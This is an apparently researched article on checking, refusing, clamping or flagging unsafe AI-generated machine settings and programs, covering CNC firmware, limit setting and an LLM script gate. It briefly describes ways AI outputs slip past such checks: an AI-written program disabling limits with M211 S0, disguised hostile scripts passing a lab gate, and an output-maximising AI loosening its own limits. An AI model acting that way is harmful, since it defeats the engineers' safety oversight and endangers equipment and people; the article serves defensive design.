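# Refusing, changing or flagging unsafe AI outputs in manufacturing: hard limits and advisory warnings

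## How an AI output reaches a machine, and three ways to answer an unsafe one

Manufacturers use artificial intelligence to propose machine settings, such as spindle speed or oven temperature, and sequences of moves for cutting parts. Each proposal, or *output*, may be a single value, a set of values or a complete program. Some outputs are unsafe. A grinding wheel that turns too fast can burst, and a cutting tool that travels past the end of its axis runs into the machine's frame. Something between the AI system and the machine has to deal with such outputs. It can refuse them, change them to something permissible, or let them through with a warning.

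People have been typing bad numbers into machines for decades, and the conventional computers that drive machines already use all three responses. Their source code and manuals are public, so they are a good place to see how the responses differ.

### From the AI system to the heater

An AI system might propose a temperature of 210 °C for an oven that cures painted parts. The proposal first reaches validation code, an ordinary program that checks the AI's outputs. At its simplest, this code confirms that 210 is a number, that the unit is Celsius and not Fahrenheit, and that the value lies within the range an engineer has set for this oven. If the value passes, the code writes it to the *controller*, the conventional computer that drives the machine. This is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC) on an oven and a numerical controller (CNC) on a milling machine.

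The 210 is now a *setpoint*, the value the controller must reach and hold. The controller repeatedly reads a temperature sensor, compares each reading with 210, and adjusts the share of time the heating element is on. The output does not become heat until this step. Larger factories put more software in between. A supervisory system (SCADA) lets operators watch and adjust the process. A manufacturing execution system helps to run production jobs and may load the *recipe*, the full set of steps and setpoints for making one product.

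A separate safety system sits beside this chain. On the oven, it could be a cut-out with its own sensor that disconnects the heater at 250 °C, whatever the setpoint. Engineers build such safety functions to a stated reliability and keep them independent of the controller, so the cut-out works the same way whether an AI system, an operator or a stuck relay caused the overheating.

A check's place in the chain determines what information it can use. A controller has the live temperature but often no record of what is in the oven, so a PLC with an upper limit of 250 °C will accept 210 °C for a plastic part that softens at 120 °C. Validation code can look up the part but may not have the current temperature unless someone has connected it to a live reading.

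### Advice, programs and live control

How much the checks have to do depends on the AI system's job. The AI has the least control when it only advises a person. For example, a process engineer reads "210 °C" on a screen, decides whether it makes sense, and then chooses whether to type it in. The engineer is then the first check, though not necessarily a reliable one.

An AI system can also write a program or recipe before a run. The output may be thousands of lines long, and nobody will read every line with equal care. But software can check the whole program, or simulate it, while the machine stands still, and a refusal at this stage only delays the run.

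Live control is harder because the AI system changes setpoints during the run, perhaps every few seconds, while the oven is hot or the tool is cutting metal. The check has to finish before the next value arrives. Refusing a value either leaves the machine running at the previous setpoint or stops it, and both can cause problems.

As of 2026, AI agents in factories mostly do the first of these jobs. An agent is AI software that carries out steps in a workflow with some independence. TechTarget describes industrial agents that help to work out which technician to assign, which part a repair needs, or when a person should review a recommendation, and reports that their use in production is still limited. It cites a 2026 qualitative study in which many organisations still struggled to verify what agents produce, partly because the outputs are nondeterministic, meaning the same request can give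 different results. The article gives no count of factories and covers only agents, so it does not show how many plants let narrower optimisation software write setpoints directly.

The article mentions a supervisor agent that is relevant to the validation step. TheLoops, an agent company that the industrial software firm IFS acquired in 2025, says this agent evaluates whether other agents follow their rules. TechTarget argues that people must still decide which rules matter and when a recommendation should not become an action. Checking a numerical bound, such as comparing 210 with 250, does not need an AI system, and a plain comparison gives the same answer every time.

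### One command, three responses

Suppose that an axis can travel from 0 to 650 mm, and a program orders a move to 700 mm.

To *refuse* the output is to carry out none of it. The axis stays where it is, and normally somebody gets an error message. To *clamp* the output is to replace the out-of-range value with the nearest permissible one, so the axis moves to 650 mm and stops. An *advisory warning* is a message that the output is doubtful, but the move to 700 mm still goes ahead, either at once or after a person confirms it. If the limit was right and the person confirms anyway, the axis hits something.

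The responses differ in where the axis ends up, which a message alone does not determine. If a controller moves the axis to 650 mm and displays "target adjusted", it has clamped the move as well as warned about it.

A single setting can determine whether a controller refuses an unsafe move or only warns about it. SEW-Eurodrive's *Software limit switches*, part of the documentation for an industrial motion controller, covers point-to-point moves of a machine with several joints. The controller checks whether the joints would stay within their ranges on the way to the target. If they would not, it issues error 0x7E64 when the software limit switches are active and warning 0x17E64 when someone has deactivated them. The check runs in both cases, so an auditor who knows only that the range is checked cannot tell whether anything blocks the move.

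### What Grbl, Klipper and Marlin do

Three open-source controllers show how much practice varies. Grbl runs small milling machines and engravers, while Klipper and Marlin mostly run 3D printers. All three take G-code, a text format in which each line is a command, such as a move to a given coordinate. They can also be set up with a *software travel limit*, a bound on axis position that the controller checks in software.

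Grbl's configuration manual describes its version as a safety feature that compares each new motion with the known size of the machine. For this to work, the operator must enable homing, which establishes the machine's position by running each axis to a switch at a known location, and must enter the true travel of each axis. If a program includes a move beyond that travel, Grbl stops the motion, turns off the spindle and coolant, and enters an alarm state.

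Grbl's *limits.c* (Jeon and Skogsrud) checks the target of a move before the move joins the queue. Everything already in the queue has passed the same check, so there is no emergency, and the code can slow the machine to a controlled stop without losing track of its position. It then resets the system and raises the alarm. The tool stops partway through earlier, valid moves, leaving the part half cut. Grbl has refused the bad move, but much of the program has already run. If the AI output is the whole program, a refusal in the strict sense has to come before the first line runs.

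A jog is a manual move, typically made by an operator who holds down a button to position the tool. According to Grbl's documentation, a jog beyond the machine's travel returns an error and does not execute, whereas the same distance in a program would raise an alarm. Grbl's source code confirms that the jog function checks the target and returns "travel exceeded" before it plans any motion. The difference makes sense because nothing depends on a single jog, so the controller can drop it and wait for the next. The later lines of a program assume that the earlier ones ran, so a controller that skipped one line and carried on could drive the tool through the part from the wrong starting point. Grbl's list of messages gives a similar reason for requiring a reset after a limit alarm, which is to stop the sending computer from streaming more commands before anyone has acknowledged the problem.

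Grbl refuses out-of-range positions, but it clamps speeds. According to the manual, if a program sets a spindle speed above the maximum, Grbl outputs the maximum. If the program sets a nonzero speed below the minimum, Grbl accepts the command and runs the spindle at the minimum, which is faster than programmed. If the feed rate is too high for any axis, Grbl slows the whole move. Other controllers can return an error instead. Rockwell Automation's *Motion Error Codes .ERR*, for industrial PLCs, lists the error "Parameter Out Of Range" for a jog instruction with an out-of-range speed, and the remedy is for the programmer to change the speed.

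Klipper refuses moves outside its configured limits. *Move out of range*, an entry in the knowledge base on its user forum, explains the resulting error, which lists the target's coordinates so that the user can compare them with the minimum and maximum of each axis. According to the entry, either the program specified a point outside the limits, or it specified a permissible point that a later correction moved outside them. Printers often store a map of how uneven their bed is and adjust the nozzle's height to follow it. If the minimum height is 0, a correction to −0.2 mm is enough to trigger the error, and the entry suggests lowering the minimum to about −2. A value can therefore pass validation upstream and still fail at the controller because it changed on the way.

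The evidence for Klipper is weaker than for Grbl because it comes from users, not the code. In a forum report, *Timer too close after moving to X out of range*, one user says that an out-of-range target normally produces the expected error and the print head does not move. With a bed map loaded, however, a very distant target produced an unrelated timing error. The user suspected that the program calculates the height corrections before checking the coordinates. This is one person's diagnosis, but it is a plausible way for a refusal to go wrong when a coordinate is a million times too large.

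Lahteine, in *[1.1.x] Software endstop options by axis*, a change to the Marlin source code, shows how Marlin clamps targets. For each axis, the function clamp_to_software_endstops raises a target below the minimum to the minimum and lowers a target above the maximum to the maximum. It prints no message and returns nothing to indicate the change. In that version, the X and Y limits apply only to machines with straight, independent axes, and a user can switch them off axis by axis. At least one example configuration, for a Folger Tech printer, has the minimum limits off and the maximum limits on.

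| Controller and command | What the machine does | Message | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grbl, move in a program | Comes to a controlled stop; spindle and coolant go off | Alarm 2, then a reset | Refuses the move and ends the job | Source code (Jeon and Skogsrud) |
| Grbl, jog | Stays where it is | Error 15 | Refuses the move | Source code (Grbl) |
| Klipper, move | Does not make the move | "Move out of range", with coordinates | Refuses the move | User forum (*Move out of range*) |
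| Marlin, move | Goes to the boundary | None from the clamping function | Clamps the target | Source code (Lahteine) |

A forum thread, *Y axis limited to 650mm?*, shows what the Marlin row means in practice. A hobbyist had built a large ZenXY, a machine that draws patterns in sand, with a working area of 600 by 1,200 mm. The first test design came out fine except that its far end was flattened, as if cut off at 650 mm. The builder asked whether the firmware had a limit they did not know about, and briefly worried that the hardware was the cause and they would have to buy a new circuit board. Another member pointed to Marlin's software endstops, and the advice was to correct the bed size in the configuration and leave the endstops on. The thread ends before the builder reports back, so the diagnosis is likely but unconfirmed.

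The design in that case was safe and fitted the machine, but the stored limit was apparently wrong. A refusal would have stopped the drawing at the first line past 650 mm and given a reason. Clamping instead let the job finish, and the builder had to work out from the drawing's shape that anything had happened, which is the typical harm of clamping.

People also carry their expectations from one controller to another. In the thread *New to Smoothieware, are travel limits supported?*, one poster warned that users coming from Marlin would assume Smoothieware had software travel limits, which it lacked at the time, and would damage their machines. The same risk arises with an AI system whose developers tested it on a Marlin machine. Its over-long moves did no visible harm there, but they will do harm on a controller without limits.

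### Two meanings of "soft limit"

Two industries use "hard" and "soft" to mean different things, which causes confusion. In machine tools, "soft" means software. Easel's *Grbl v1.1 Settings Reference* defines soft limits as travel limits that software enforces, and hard limits as physical switches. Both stop the machine, but a switch halts the motors abruptly, and Grbl may lose its position as a result.

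In hospitals, a soft limit is one that a person can override. An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, holds a library of dose limits. A nurse who enters a dose beyond a soft limit sees an alert and can confirm the dose and continue. A hard limit blocks the dose. An engineer from a medical company who hears that a milling machine "has soft limits" may therefore wrongly conclude that the operator can override them. A machinist who hears the same about a pump may make the more dangerous mistake of assuming that it will block an overdose.

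*Software travel limit* is a clearer name for what machinists call a soft limit, and *advisory warning* is a clearer name for what nurses call one. *Hard limit* is most useful in roughly its hospital sense, a bound that the person or AI system issuing the command cannot override at that moment, whether it is a switch or code.

By that definition, a software travel limit may or may not be a hard limit. A settings command can turn off Grbl's limit, but Grbl rejects settings commands unless it is idle, so a program cannot remove the limit in the middle of a job. An AI system with free access to the connection could still do so between jobs. In Marlin, a program can disable the software endstops while it runs, because the command that Marlin's source code lists for this, M211 S0, is an ordinary line of G-code. An AI-written program that contains M211 S0 can therefore remove the limit without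 an *override*, which is a deliberate, authorised decision to let an output through despite a limit.

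## Setting the limits

Refusing, changing and flagging an output all involve comparing it with a limit that someone entered beforehand. A limit that is too strict spoils harmless work, as apparently happened on the sand-drawing machine, but one that is too generous does more damage because every check that uses it will pass unsafe values.

Engineers can set a limit in four steps. They list the parameters an output can affect and find the value at which each one causes harm. They then subtract a margin for anything that could push the machine past its setpoint, and set a narrower range for normal production.

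### Parameters and their physical limits

The list starts with the values the AI system writes directly, such as the oven's temperature, curing time and fan speed. A machine program can change many more settings, including some that are not physical quantities. The command M211 S0, which turns off Marlin's travel limits, belongs on the list too.

Some quantities need limits even though no AI output sets them directly. Chemical Engineering's *CSB Issues Final Investigation Report on 2023 Marathon Plant Fire* describes a case investigated by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). A blocked air supply to the burners contributed to dangerously high temperatures in a fired heater, and a tube overheated and ruptured. The plant had no effective alarms to warn staff when the tube metal exceeded its safe temperature. If an AI system adjusted such a heater, all its settings could be in range while the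 tubes overheated, so the tubes need their own temperature limit and sensor.

The physical limits come from three kinds of evidence. Equipment data gives the machine's limits, such as the length of an axis or the rated speed of a grinding wheel. Material data shows what the product can withstand. Hazard analysis, in which a team works through what could go wrong and how badly, identifies limits that appear in neither. One example is the minimum airflow that keeps solvent vapour in a paint oven from reaching an explosive concentration. When a parameter has several limits, the strictest one applies.

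### Subtracting the margins

Suppose that a material in the oven degrades at 240 °C. The setpoint has to be lower than that, because the oven does not hold its setpoint exactly. Three effects can make the material hotter than the number on the screen:

- The sensor may read up to 3 °C too low.
- The temperature may overshoot by up to 4 °C, because the heating element and the oven walls keep releasing heat after the power goes off.
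- The sensor, controller and relay together take 6 seconds to switch the heater off. At 0.5 °C per second, the oven gains another 3 °C in that time.

The highest permitted setpoint is therefore 240 − 3 − 4 − 3 = 230 °C. A proposed setpoint of 235 °C is unsafe, although it is below the temperature at which the material degrades.

Engineers can easily count the same margin twice. If an engineer measures overshoot by heating the real oven and recording the peak, the measurement already includes the effect of the 6-second delay, so the engineer should not subtract another 3 °C for it.

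Adding the margins together allows for every error going the wrong way at once, which can happen here because the errors are not random. The overshoot and the delay occur every time the oven heats up, and a sensor that reads 3 °C low may do so all day. For independent random errors, engineers often take the square root of the sum of the squares instead. Here that would give √(3² + 4² + 3²), or about 5.8 °C, and a limit of about 234 °C. With a setpoint of 234 °C, the material could reach 244 °C.

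The oven's separate cut-out, set to 250 °C, may prevent a fire, but it will not protect a material that degrades at 240 °C. If an engineer copies 250 °C into the validation code because it is the oven's limit, the code will allow temperatures that degrade the material.

Normal production on this oven runs from 205 to 220 °C. This inner range comes from production records, not from the degradation temperature. A proposal of 226 °C will not harm the material, but it is unusual enough to suggest that the AI system has the wrong recipe or a bad reading. A hard limit of 220 °C would catch the same mistakes, but it would also block the occasional thick part that needs 226 °C. A refusal or shutdown triggered by a safe output is called a *nuisance stop*.

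### Tiered limits in refineries and drug plants

Other industries have used nested ranges like these for years. Refineries call them integrity operating windows. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 584 defines these as limits on process variables that can affect the equipment if the process stays outside the limits for a set time. It divides them into critical, standard and informational limits.

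In a 2020 magazine article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), metallurgical engineer Jerold Danis gives examples from refineries. Acidic conditions at the top of a crude oil distillation tower cross a critical limit, because they can corrode the metal rapidly. Extra sulfur in the feed crosses a standard limit, because it speeds up corrosion but usually leaves time to plan a response. Nitrogen in the feed is informational. Operators cannot readily control it, but it contributes to salts that can later pit the metal.

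Drug manufacturers use two tiers of limits. The World Health Organization, as quoted in *Glossary of Terms*, a collection of pharmaceutical definitions, defines an *alert limit* as the point at which a critical parameter has left its normal operating range and someone may need to act before it reaches the *action limit*. Pharma Now, a trade publication, defines an action limit as a threshold that requires a defined and documented response.

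| Limit | What crossing it means | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (API RP 584) | Equipment deteriorates quickly, typically in hours to days | Operator acts at once |
| Standard (API RP 584) | Damage builds up, typically over weeks to months | Staff correct it within a set time |
| Informational (API RP 584) | Long-term damage may be developing | Specialists follow the trend, often without an alarm |
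| Action (drug manufacturing) | A parameter has passed a preset threshold | Staff carry out a documented response |
| Alert (drug manufacturing) | A parameter has drifted from normal | Staff review it, and may not need to correct anything |

The time scales for critical and standard limits come from Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020). They show that the tiers depend on how much time is left to respond, so a designer who adopts the refinery's labels should not also copy its times. At 0.5 °C per second, the oven goes from 230 to 240 °C in 20 seconds. Operators can't be relied on to notice and respond that quickly, so the oven's outer limit has to work automatically.

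The labels also vary between sites. An article from AFPM, a refiners' trade association, reports that some refineries treat these windows as safe operating limits that need an immediate response, while at others a critical limit allows 24 to 48 hours to respond. A list of limits for an AI system should therefore give the response time for each one.

Connect 2 Cleanrooms' *Alert Level* quotes a draft of the European rules for sterile medicines, under which manufacturers set alert levels from historical data and review them periodically. The oven's 205 to 220 °C range comes about in the same way. The difference is that alert limits normally apply to measurements, so the process has already drifted when someone crosses one. Validation code can apply the same range to a proposed setpoint before the oven heats up at all. (Which response each tier should trigger is a separate decision.)

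### Limits that depend on the machine's state

A limit stored as a single number is correct only while the conditions it was based on stay the same. For example, a grinding wheel can burst if its rim moves too fast, and rim speed depends on the wheel's diameter as well as how fast it turns. If two wheels are rated for 50 metres per second at the rim, one 200 mm across can turn at about 4,770 revolutions per minute, but one 400 mm across can turn at only half that. If someone fits the larger wheel without changing the old limit, the check will allow up to twice the rated rim speed.

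The length of a cutting tool limits how deep it can cut, because the holder that grips it is much wider. *MillBill* (2026), a system in which a language model plans machining operations, tests for this. For any point the tool has to reach, software finds the tallest part of the workpiece close enough for the holder to hit. The height difference between that part and the point must not exceed the tool's usable length. A tool with 30 mm of usable length cannot reach the floor of a narrow pocket 40 mm deep, while a 50 mm tool might. Passing the test is necessary but does not guarantee that the holder will clear the workpiece, because the test does not model the whole holder.

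The workpiece also changes. When a part needs cutting from several sides, *MillBill* plans each later stage using a simulation of the material left by the earlier stages, because a plan based on the original block would be wrong by the second stage.

To use limits like these, the check needs data on which wheel, tool or workpiece is on the machine. Without that data, the safe choice is the strictest limit for anything that could be fitted.

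### Limits on rates of change

An AI system that controls the oven in real time can keep every setpoint between 205 and 220 °C and still do harm by changing the temperature too quickly. Rapid heating can crack a brittle part. Repeated heating and cooling makes metal expand and contract until cracks grow, a process called thermal fatigue.

A rate limit has to restrict change per unit of time, not per command. Suppose the oven's temperature may change by at most 2 °C per minute. A rule that allows 1 °C per command would not enforce this, because an AI system that sends a command every 5 seconds could raise the setpoint by 12 °C in a minute. Under the per-minute limit, going from 205 to 220 °C takes at least seven and a half minutes. This limit alone does not prevent fatigue, because the AI system could still move the temperature slowly up and down all day. If fatigue is the hazard, the number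 of cycles needs a limit as well.

Published rates are not always usable. Materials Performance's *Chemical Safety Board* (2019) describes a gas plant explosion that the CSB traced to thermal fatigue in a heat exchanger. William Hougland, a CSB investigator, said that several plant operators had reported that the limits and rates in industry guidance "may not be realistic". An engineer who copies a rate from guidance should therefore compare it with the plant's records. If normal start-ups exceed the rate, either the plant is damaging its equipment or the rate is wrong. The check cannot be switched on until someone finds out which is true.

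### Why a bound on each number cannot catch a collision

A program can stay within every numerical limit and still crash the machine. Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, gives an example with one axis that runs from 0 to 10. The *stock* (the raw material for the part) occupies positions 4 to 6, and a clamp occupies 8 and 9. The tool has just cut through the stock and is at 6. The next line of the program is G00 X9, a rapid move to position 9. A software travel limit allows the move because 9 is between 0 and 10, but the tool hits the clamp.

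Forbidding 8 and 9 as targets would not help much, because a move to 10, which is in free space, would still pass through the clamp. Forbidding everything above 7 would work in this example. On a real machine, though, X = 9 is safe if the tool is high enough to pass over the clamp. Separate minimum and maximum values for X, Y and Z cannot describe the free space around a clamp, because they can only define a box.

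Lee's method checks the whole path instead. Software divides the workspace into small cells and labels each cell as tool, stock, environment or empty, where "environment" includes clamps and other fixtures. For each move, it then finds every cell the tool would pass through:

V = path ⊕ T ⊕ B

Here *path* is the set of cells along the route, T is the shape of the tool, and B is a safety margin around it. The symbol ⊕ stands for a Minkowski sum, which places a copy of the padded tool at every cell on the route. A rapid move passes only if V contains no stock or environment. A cutting move may go through stock but not environment. On a rapid move the axes might not stay in step, so the tool might not follow a straight line. Lee therefore treats the whole box between the start and the target as the path.

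The rule comes from separation logic, which computer scientists developed to prove that one part of a program does not interfere with another part's memory. Its central operator joins two statements only when they concern different memory cells. Lee treats positions in the machine as memory cells. If the tool and the clamp would occupy the same cell, the proof fails and the software reports a collision before anything moves.

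The labels also change as the program runs. Before the cut, a rapid move to position 5 fails because stock is in the way. The cutting move changes cells 4 to 6 from stock to empty space, and the same command then passes.

*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026) applies the method to programs written by a language model. The software takes the shapes of the stock and fixtures from a design file, pads them by a margin such as 2 mm, and includes them in the model's instructions. If the proof fails, the model receives the line number and a box around the collision, and tries again.

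Neither paper reports tests on a machine. The first relies on worked cases, and Lee says experimental validation of the second system is ongoing. The proof also holds only for the layout in the computer. If an operator moves a clamp by 20 mm and does not update the file, the software will prove only that the tool misses the clamp's old position. Lee's claim that the feedback has no false positives is too strong, because the padding and the box around rapid moves will both cause the software to reject some paths that would have cleared the clamp.

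The method also misses some hazards. It allows a cutting move through any stock, including the part that should become the finished product, and it does not check speeds. *CNCGEN* (2026), which generates machining plans from part models, has a similar gap. Its geometric check measures how much material the tool removes, but not cutting force, tool wear or whether the feeds and speeds are suitable. A machine with a collision check still needs numerical limits on these parameters and some constraints on combinations of them.

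### Comparing a long program with an operating envelope

Unlike a single setpoint, a program of several thousand lines has to be searched for the values to check. Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ADAM*, built a system that does this for 3D printing, looking for files that would produce a defective part. It splits the work between three large language models (LLMs) and ordinary code.

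One model reads the G-code and fills in a fixed form with fields such as temperatures, layer heights and fan settings. Another reads the manuals for the printer and the material, and fills in a matching form with the recommended ranges. Ordinary code then compares the two forms. If a manual recommended 190 to 230 °C for the nozzle and the file set 240 °C, the code would record "above", a deviation of 10 °C, and that deviation as a fraction of the range's width, 0.25. The last model receives a table of these results along with parts of the G-code, and predicts whether the print will be sound or have one of four defects.

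Eslaminia and colleagues tested the system on 200 files for two printers and two materials. They printed and inspected every part, so they knew the right answers. The best combination of models classified 87.5% of the files correctly. A single model that read the G-code directly, with a carefully engineered prompt, classified 59.5% correctly. In a separate test on 20 files, the best extraction model got 94.4% of the values within tolerance, so about one value in eighteen was wrong before the comparison began.

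Most of the remaining errors were false alarms. In a preliminary test that included eight good files, the best combinations recognised only four of them. The researchers argue that a false alarm is less serious than a failed print, which is true of any one file. But four-fifths of their files were defective. In a workshop where 95 of every 100 files were good, the same error rate would wrongly flag nearly half of all files, and people would soon stop reading the warnings.

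Part of the difficulty is that the manuals give recommended ranges, not physical limits. The researchers deliberately included files with settings outside the nominal ranges that still printed well. A recommended range is more like the oven's 205 to 220 °C range than its 230 °C limit. A setting outside it can justify a second look, but a designer who makes the range a hard limit will block good work.

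The extraction step can also miss violations of hard limits. G-code files can be too long for a language model, so the system keeps only the configuration, the start-up commands, the first three layers and the last one. If the file raises the nozzle temperature in layer 40, that command may never reach the models. G-code sets temperatures with explicit commands, so an ordinary program can read every line and check each temperature against the limit. It is better to run this check first and then use a language model for the remaining questions of judgement.

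### Who should write the limits

No single specialist has all the information needed to set the limits. *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program* recommends a team of experts in mechanical engineering, corrosion, reliability and materials. (Its author works for a company that provides such services, so has an interest in recommending a large team.) The oven needs fewer people: someone who knows the material, someone who knows how the oven behaves, and an operator who knows about everyday problems, such as a door seal that leaks on cold mornings. One named person should be responsible for the list of limits. The paper recommends a steward for each refinery unit, and a detailed review after every major shutdown in case inspectors have found unexpected damage.

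The AI system that proposes the settings should not also set the limits. If it wrongly calculates that the material can withstand 260 °C, it will propose 250 °C and set a limit that allows it. The check will pass because the setting and the limit are based on the same mistake. A system trained to increase output may also set the limits too loosely, because looser limits make output easier to increase.

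Some direct evidence suggests that language models are unreliable for setting limits. In preliminary tests, Eslaminia and colleagues found that the ranges models inferred from general knowledge could differ from those in the manuals, so their system reads the manuals instead. An AI system can still help by finding the relevant page and drafting an entry, as long as an engineer checks the number against the source and the AI cannot change it afterwards.

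Keeping the limits outside the model need not reduce performance much. In *MillBill*, the machine's limits and the list of available tools sit outside the language model, which cannot select a tool that is not on the list. In simulated machining of 100 parts, the share of each surface that came out within 0.1 mm of the design was 97.4% for *MillBill*, 94.3% for the best system in which a frontier model wrote its own geometry code, and 97.0% for *MillBill*'s surrounding software without a language model. These figures measure accuracy of shape, not safety, but they show no sign that the restrictions made the model perform worse.

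### When a parameter has no limit

Some parameters will have no published limit. API states that RP 584 is not meant to be a complete list of limits, so even refineries have to derive many of their own. In LLM-ADAM, a parameter that the manuals do not cover gets an empty field, and the code leaves it out of the comparison table. Omitting it is reasonable in a system that only gives advice, but in a check that controls a machine, it would leave only the least understood parameters without a limit.

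Ordinary code can also fail to catch a missing limit. Many programming languages can represent a missing number as NaN, short for "not a number", and a greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is always false. If the limit is NaN, the rule "reject if the temperature is above the limit" will never reject anything, whereas "accept only if the temperature is at or below the limit" will reject everything until someone fills in the number, which people will notice.

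The simplest solution is to fix the parameter at a value that already works, so that the AI system cannot change it. If the AI system needs to vary it, engineers can set a provisional range from past production and widen it through supervised tests. Danis reports that some refiners require at least 12 data points before they treat a baseline as valid. After twelve good runs between 40 and 55% fan speed, engineers still don't know what happens at 60%, so the provisional limit should stay at 55% until someone has tested a higher speed.

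## Refusing an output

The simplest response to an output that breaks a limit is to refuse it. Comparing a number with a limit takes one line of code. Most of the design work goes into checking the whole output before the machine starts, choosing what the machine does after a refusal, telling the AI system what was wrong, and limiting how often it can try again.

### Checking everything before running anything

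Suppose an AI system writes a recipe for a chemical reactor. The recipe heats one ingredient to 70 °C, starts adding a second that reacts with it and gives off heat, and then raises the flow of cooling water to 140 litres per minute, above the permitted maximum of 120. If the software checks each step just before running it, the first two steps pass and the third fails. The reaction is then already giving off heat, and the software has refused the step that would have cooled it. Checking the whole recipe before running it would have caught the error before the reactor was heated.

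Machine programs have the same problem. A program that stops halfway can leave the tool buried in the part, or the part held by one clamp instead of two. It can also leave controller settings changed. For example, a G-code command can switch the controller from absolute to relative coordinates, so that X10 means "move 10 mm further" instead of "move to position 10". If the program stops before switching back and the controller keeps the setting, the next program can send the tool to the wrong place even if that program is correct.

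Refusing only part of an output can be dangerous, even when the output is just two numbers. Suppose a paint oven is curing parts at 206 °C for 20 minutes, and the AI system proposes 218 °C for 10 minutes. The minimum curing time is 12 minutes, so the software refuses the proposed time. If it still accepts the proposed temperature, the oven keeps the old time and cures the parts at 218 °C for 20 minutes, a combination that nobody proposed and that may overcook the paint.

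The software should therefore accept or reject an output as a unit, checking every value before writing any to the controller. The connection can still fail after the first value is written. One solution is to write the whole set to spare memory in the controller, which adopts all the values together when it receives a final "apply" signal.

### A detailed example from a physics laboratory

The best documented system for refusing AI-written machine programs is in a laboratory rather than a factory. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University, in which electric fields hold charged atoms in a vacuum while lasers cool and measure them. An AI agent based on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes the scripts that control the equipment through ARTIQ, the laboratory's existing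 control software.

The agent has no direct connection to the equipment. All its requests go to a gate, a separate program that either approves or blocks them. (The researchers call it a safety filter, a name that many engineers keep for software that alters commands. This one never alters anything.) A new script goes through four steps:

1. The gate searches the text of the script for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would start other programs on the computer.
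2. It runs the script on simulated devices and records every hardware operation the script would perform, including frequencies, voltages and pulses.
3. It compares each operation with the bounds that the operator has set for that particular device. A single violation blocks the whole script.
4. If everything passes, it issues a digital token that authorises one run of exactly that script.

The simulation catches violations that are hard to see in the script's text. For example, a script might raise a voltage by 0.1 V and repeat the step 200 times. No single line sets a high voltage, but the record of operations shows the voltage climbing to 20 V. The token addresses the risk that a script changes between the check and the run. It is valid only for the exact contents that the gate checked, so an edited script needs a new check.

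If a script uses a device that has no bounds, the gate blocks it and refers it to a person, who can add bounds for the device or approve that one request. The gate does the same if the simulator is unavailable. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Wang and colleagues say that channels the operator has not declared are outside the gate's scope and pass. Anyone who copies the design should test how their version handles an undeclared device.

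Some equipment has stricter limits. The operator's configuration forbids opening a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, so any script that would open it fails. The agent is not connected to the small oven that supplies the atoms. Using a waveform generator that the simulator doesn't cover requires a person's approval, and one approval can cover a set number of uses.

The gate approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts used to test whether it blocks legitimate work. The less those scripts resemble everyday ones, the weaker this evidence is. In tests with hostile scripts, the gate blocked every straightforward attempt to exceed a configured limit, but some disguised code got through.

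Another limit of the design is that the simulator returns a count of zero photons for every measurement. If a script acts differently after low and high counts, the simulation covers only the low case. The gate tries to recognise such scripts and reject them. Simulating every case soon becomes impractical, because a script with ten measurements and two possible outcomes for each has 1,024 possible paths. This would matter in a factory, where programs often depend on measurements too. A milling program, for example, may touch the part with a probe and then shift all its cuts to match. One way to check such a program is to limit the shift and simulate the cuts at both extremes, although this can miss a collision in between.

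The gate can also apply outdated limits, because it saves time by not simulating a script again once it has passed. If the operator later tightens a limit, a script approved under the old one can still run until the operator cancels its approval by hand. In a factory, a recipe approved when the oven's limit was 230 °C could keep running after an engineer had lowered the limit to 225 °C. Storing the version of the limits with each approval would prevent this, but the gate would have to repeat many simulations whenever a limit changed. Wang and colleagues chose not to repeat them because it would be too slow during routine tuning.

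Refusing an output is also easier in a laboratory. Blocking a calibration script delays the work, but the agent can revise the script while the equipment waits. A production line may be unable to wait because it has hot material in it and another batch arriving. The method also needs a good simulator of the equipment, and Wang and colleagues describe building one as the main engineering work in adapting the method to other control systems.

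### What the machine does after a refusal

If a program has not started, the machine is usually already in a safe state. In live control, the process continues after a refusal, and the system usually keeps the last accepted value.

How safe it is to keep the last value after refusing an output depends on what the value controls. If it is a setpoint of 215 °C, the controller keeps the oven near 215 °C. If the AI system sets the heater's power directly, the heater goes on heating at the same power however hot the oven gets.

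Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had this problem when they used a language model to control the power of two small laboratory heaters. On the real equipment, the model took 34 seconds on average to produce a new command, and in one case 73 seconds. The heaters kept running on the old command while it did so, and the temperatures it had been given were out of date by the time it answered. This led to more rejections, which caused more delay. The example oven heats at 0.5 °C per second, so its temperature could rise by 17 °C in 34 seconds. Its highest permitted setpoint is only 10 °C below the temperature at which the material degrades.

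Keeping the old value can also block a correction. Suppose the oven is overheating and the AI system proposes lowering the setpoint by 10 °C at once. A rule that allows only 2 °C of change per minute will block the change and leave the oven hot. If fast cooling does no harm, the rule should apply only to increases. Otherwise, an engineer has to decide in advance whether fast cooling or overheating is worse.

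Stopping the machine isn't always safe either. An injection moulding machine melts plastic in a heated barrel and uses a screw to push it into a mould. If the screw stops and the heaters go off, the plastic sets solid around the screw. If the heaters stay on, some plastics break down. Thermosetting materials, which harden permanently when heated, can cure inside the barrel, and someone has to take the machine apart. The safe response is usually to push the material out before shutting down.

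Stopping everything in a reactor whose contents give off heat is dangerous because the cooling stops too. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. A safe stop shuts off the supply of fresh ingredients but keeps the cooling and the stirrer running. Turning equipment off can be wrong even in the trapped-ion laboratory. If the radio-frequency voltage that holds the ions is turned off, all of them are lost and the operator has to load new ones, so the agent cannot turn it off without a person's approval.

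The safe state is often a short procedure that keeps some equipment on and switches the rest off in a set order. Engineers should write and test it beforehand, and the conventional controller should carry it out, because the AI system may be what failed. They also need to decide how long the machine can stay in that state. An oven can hold 215 °C for hours without damage, but the parts inside may be ruined within minutes.

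### Giving a reason and limiting new attempts

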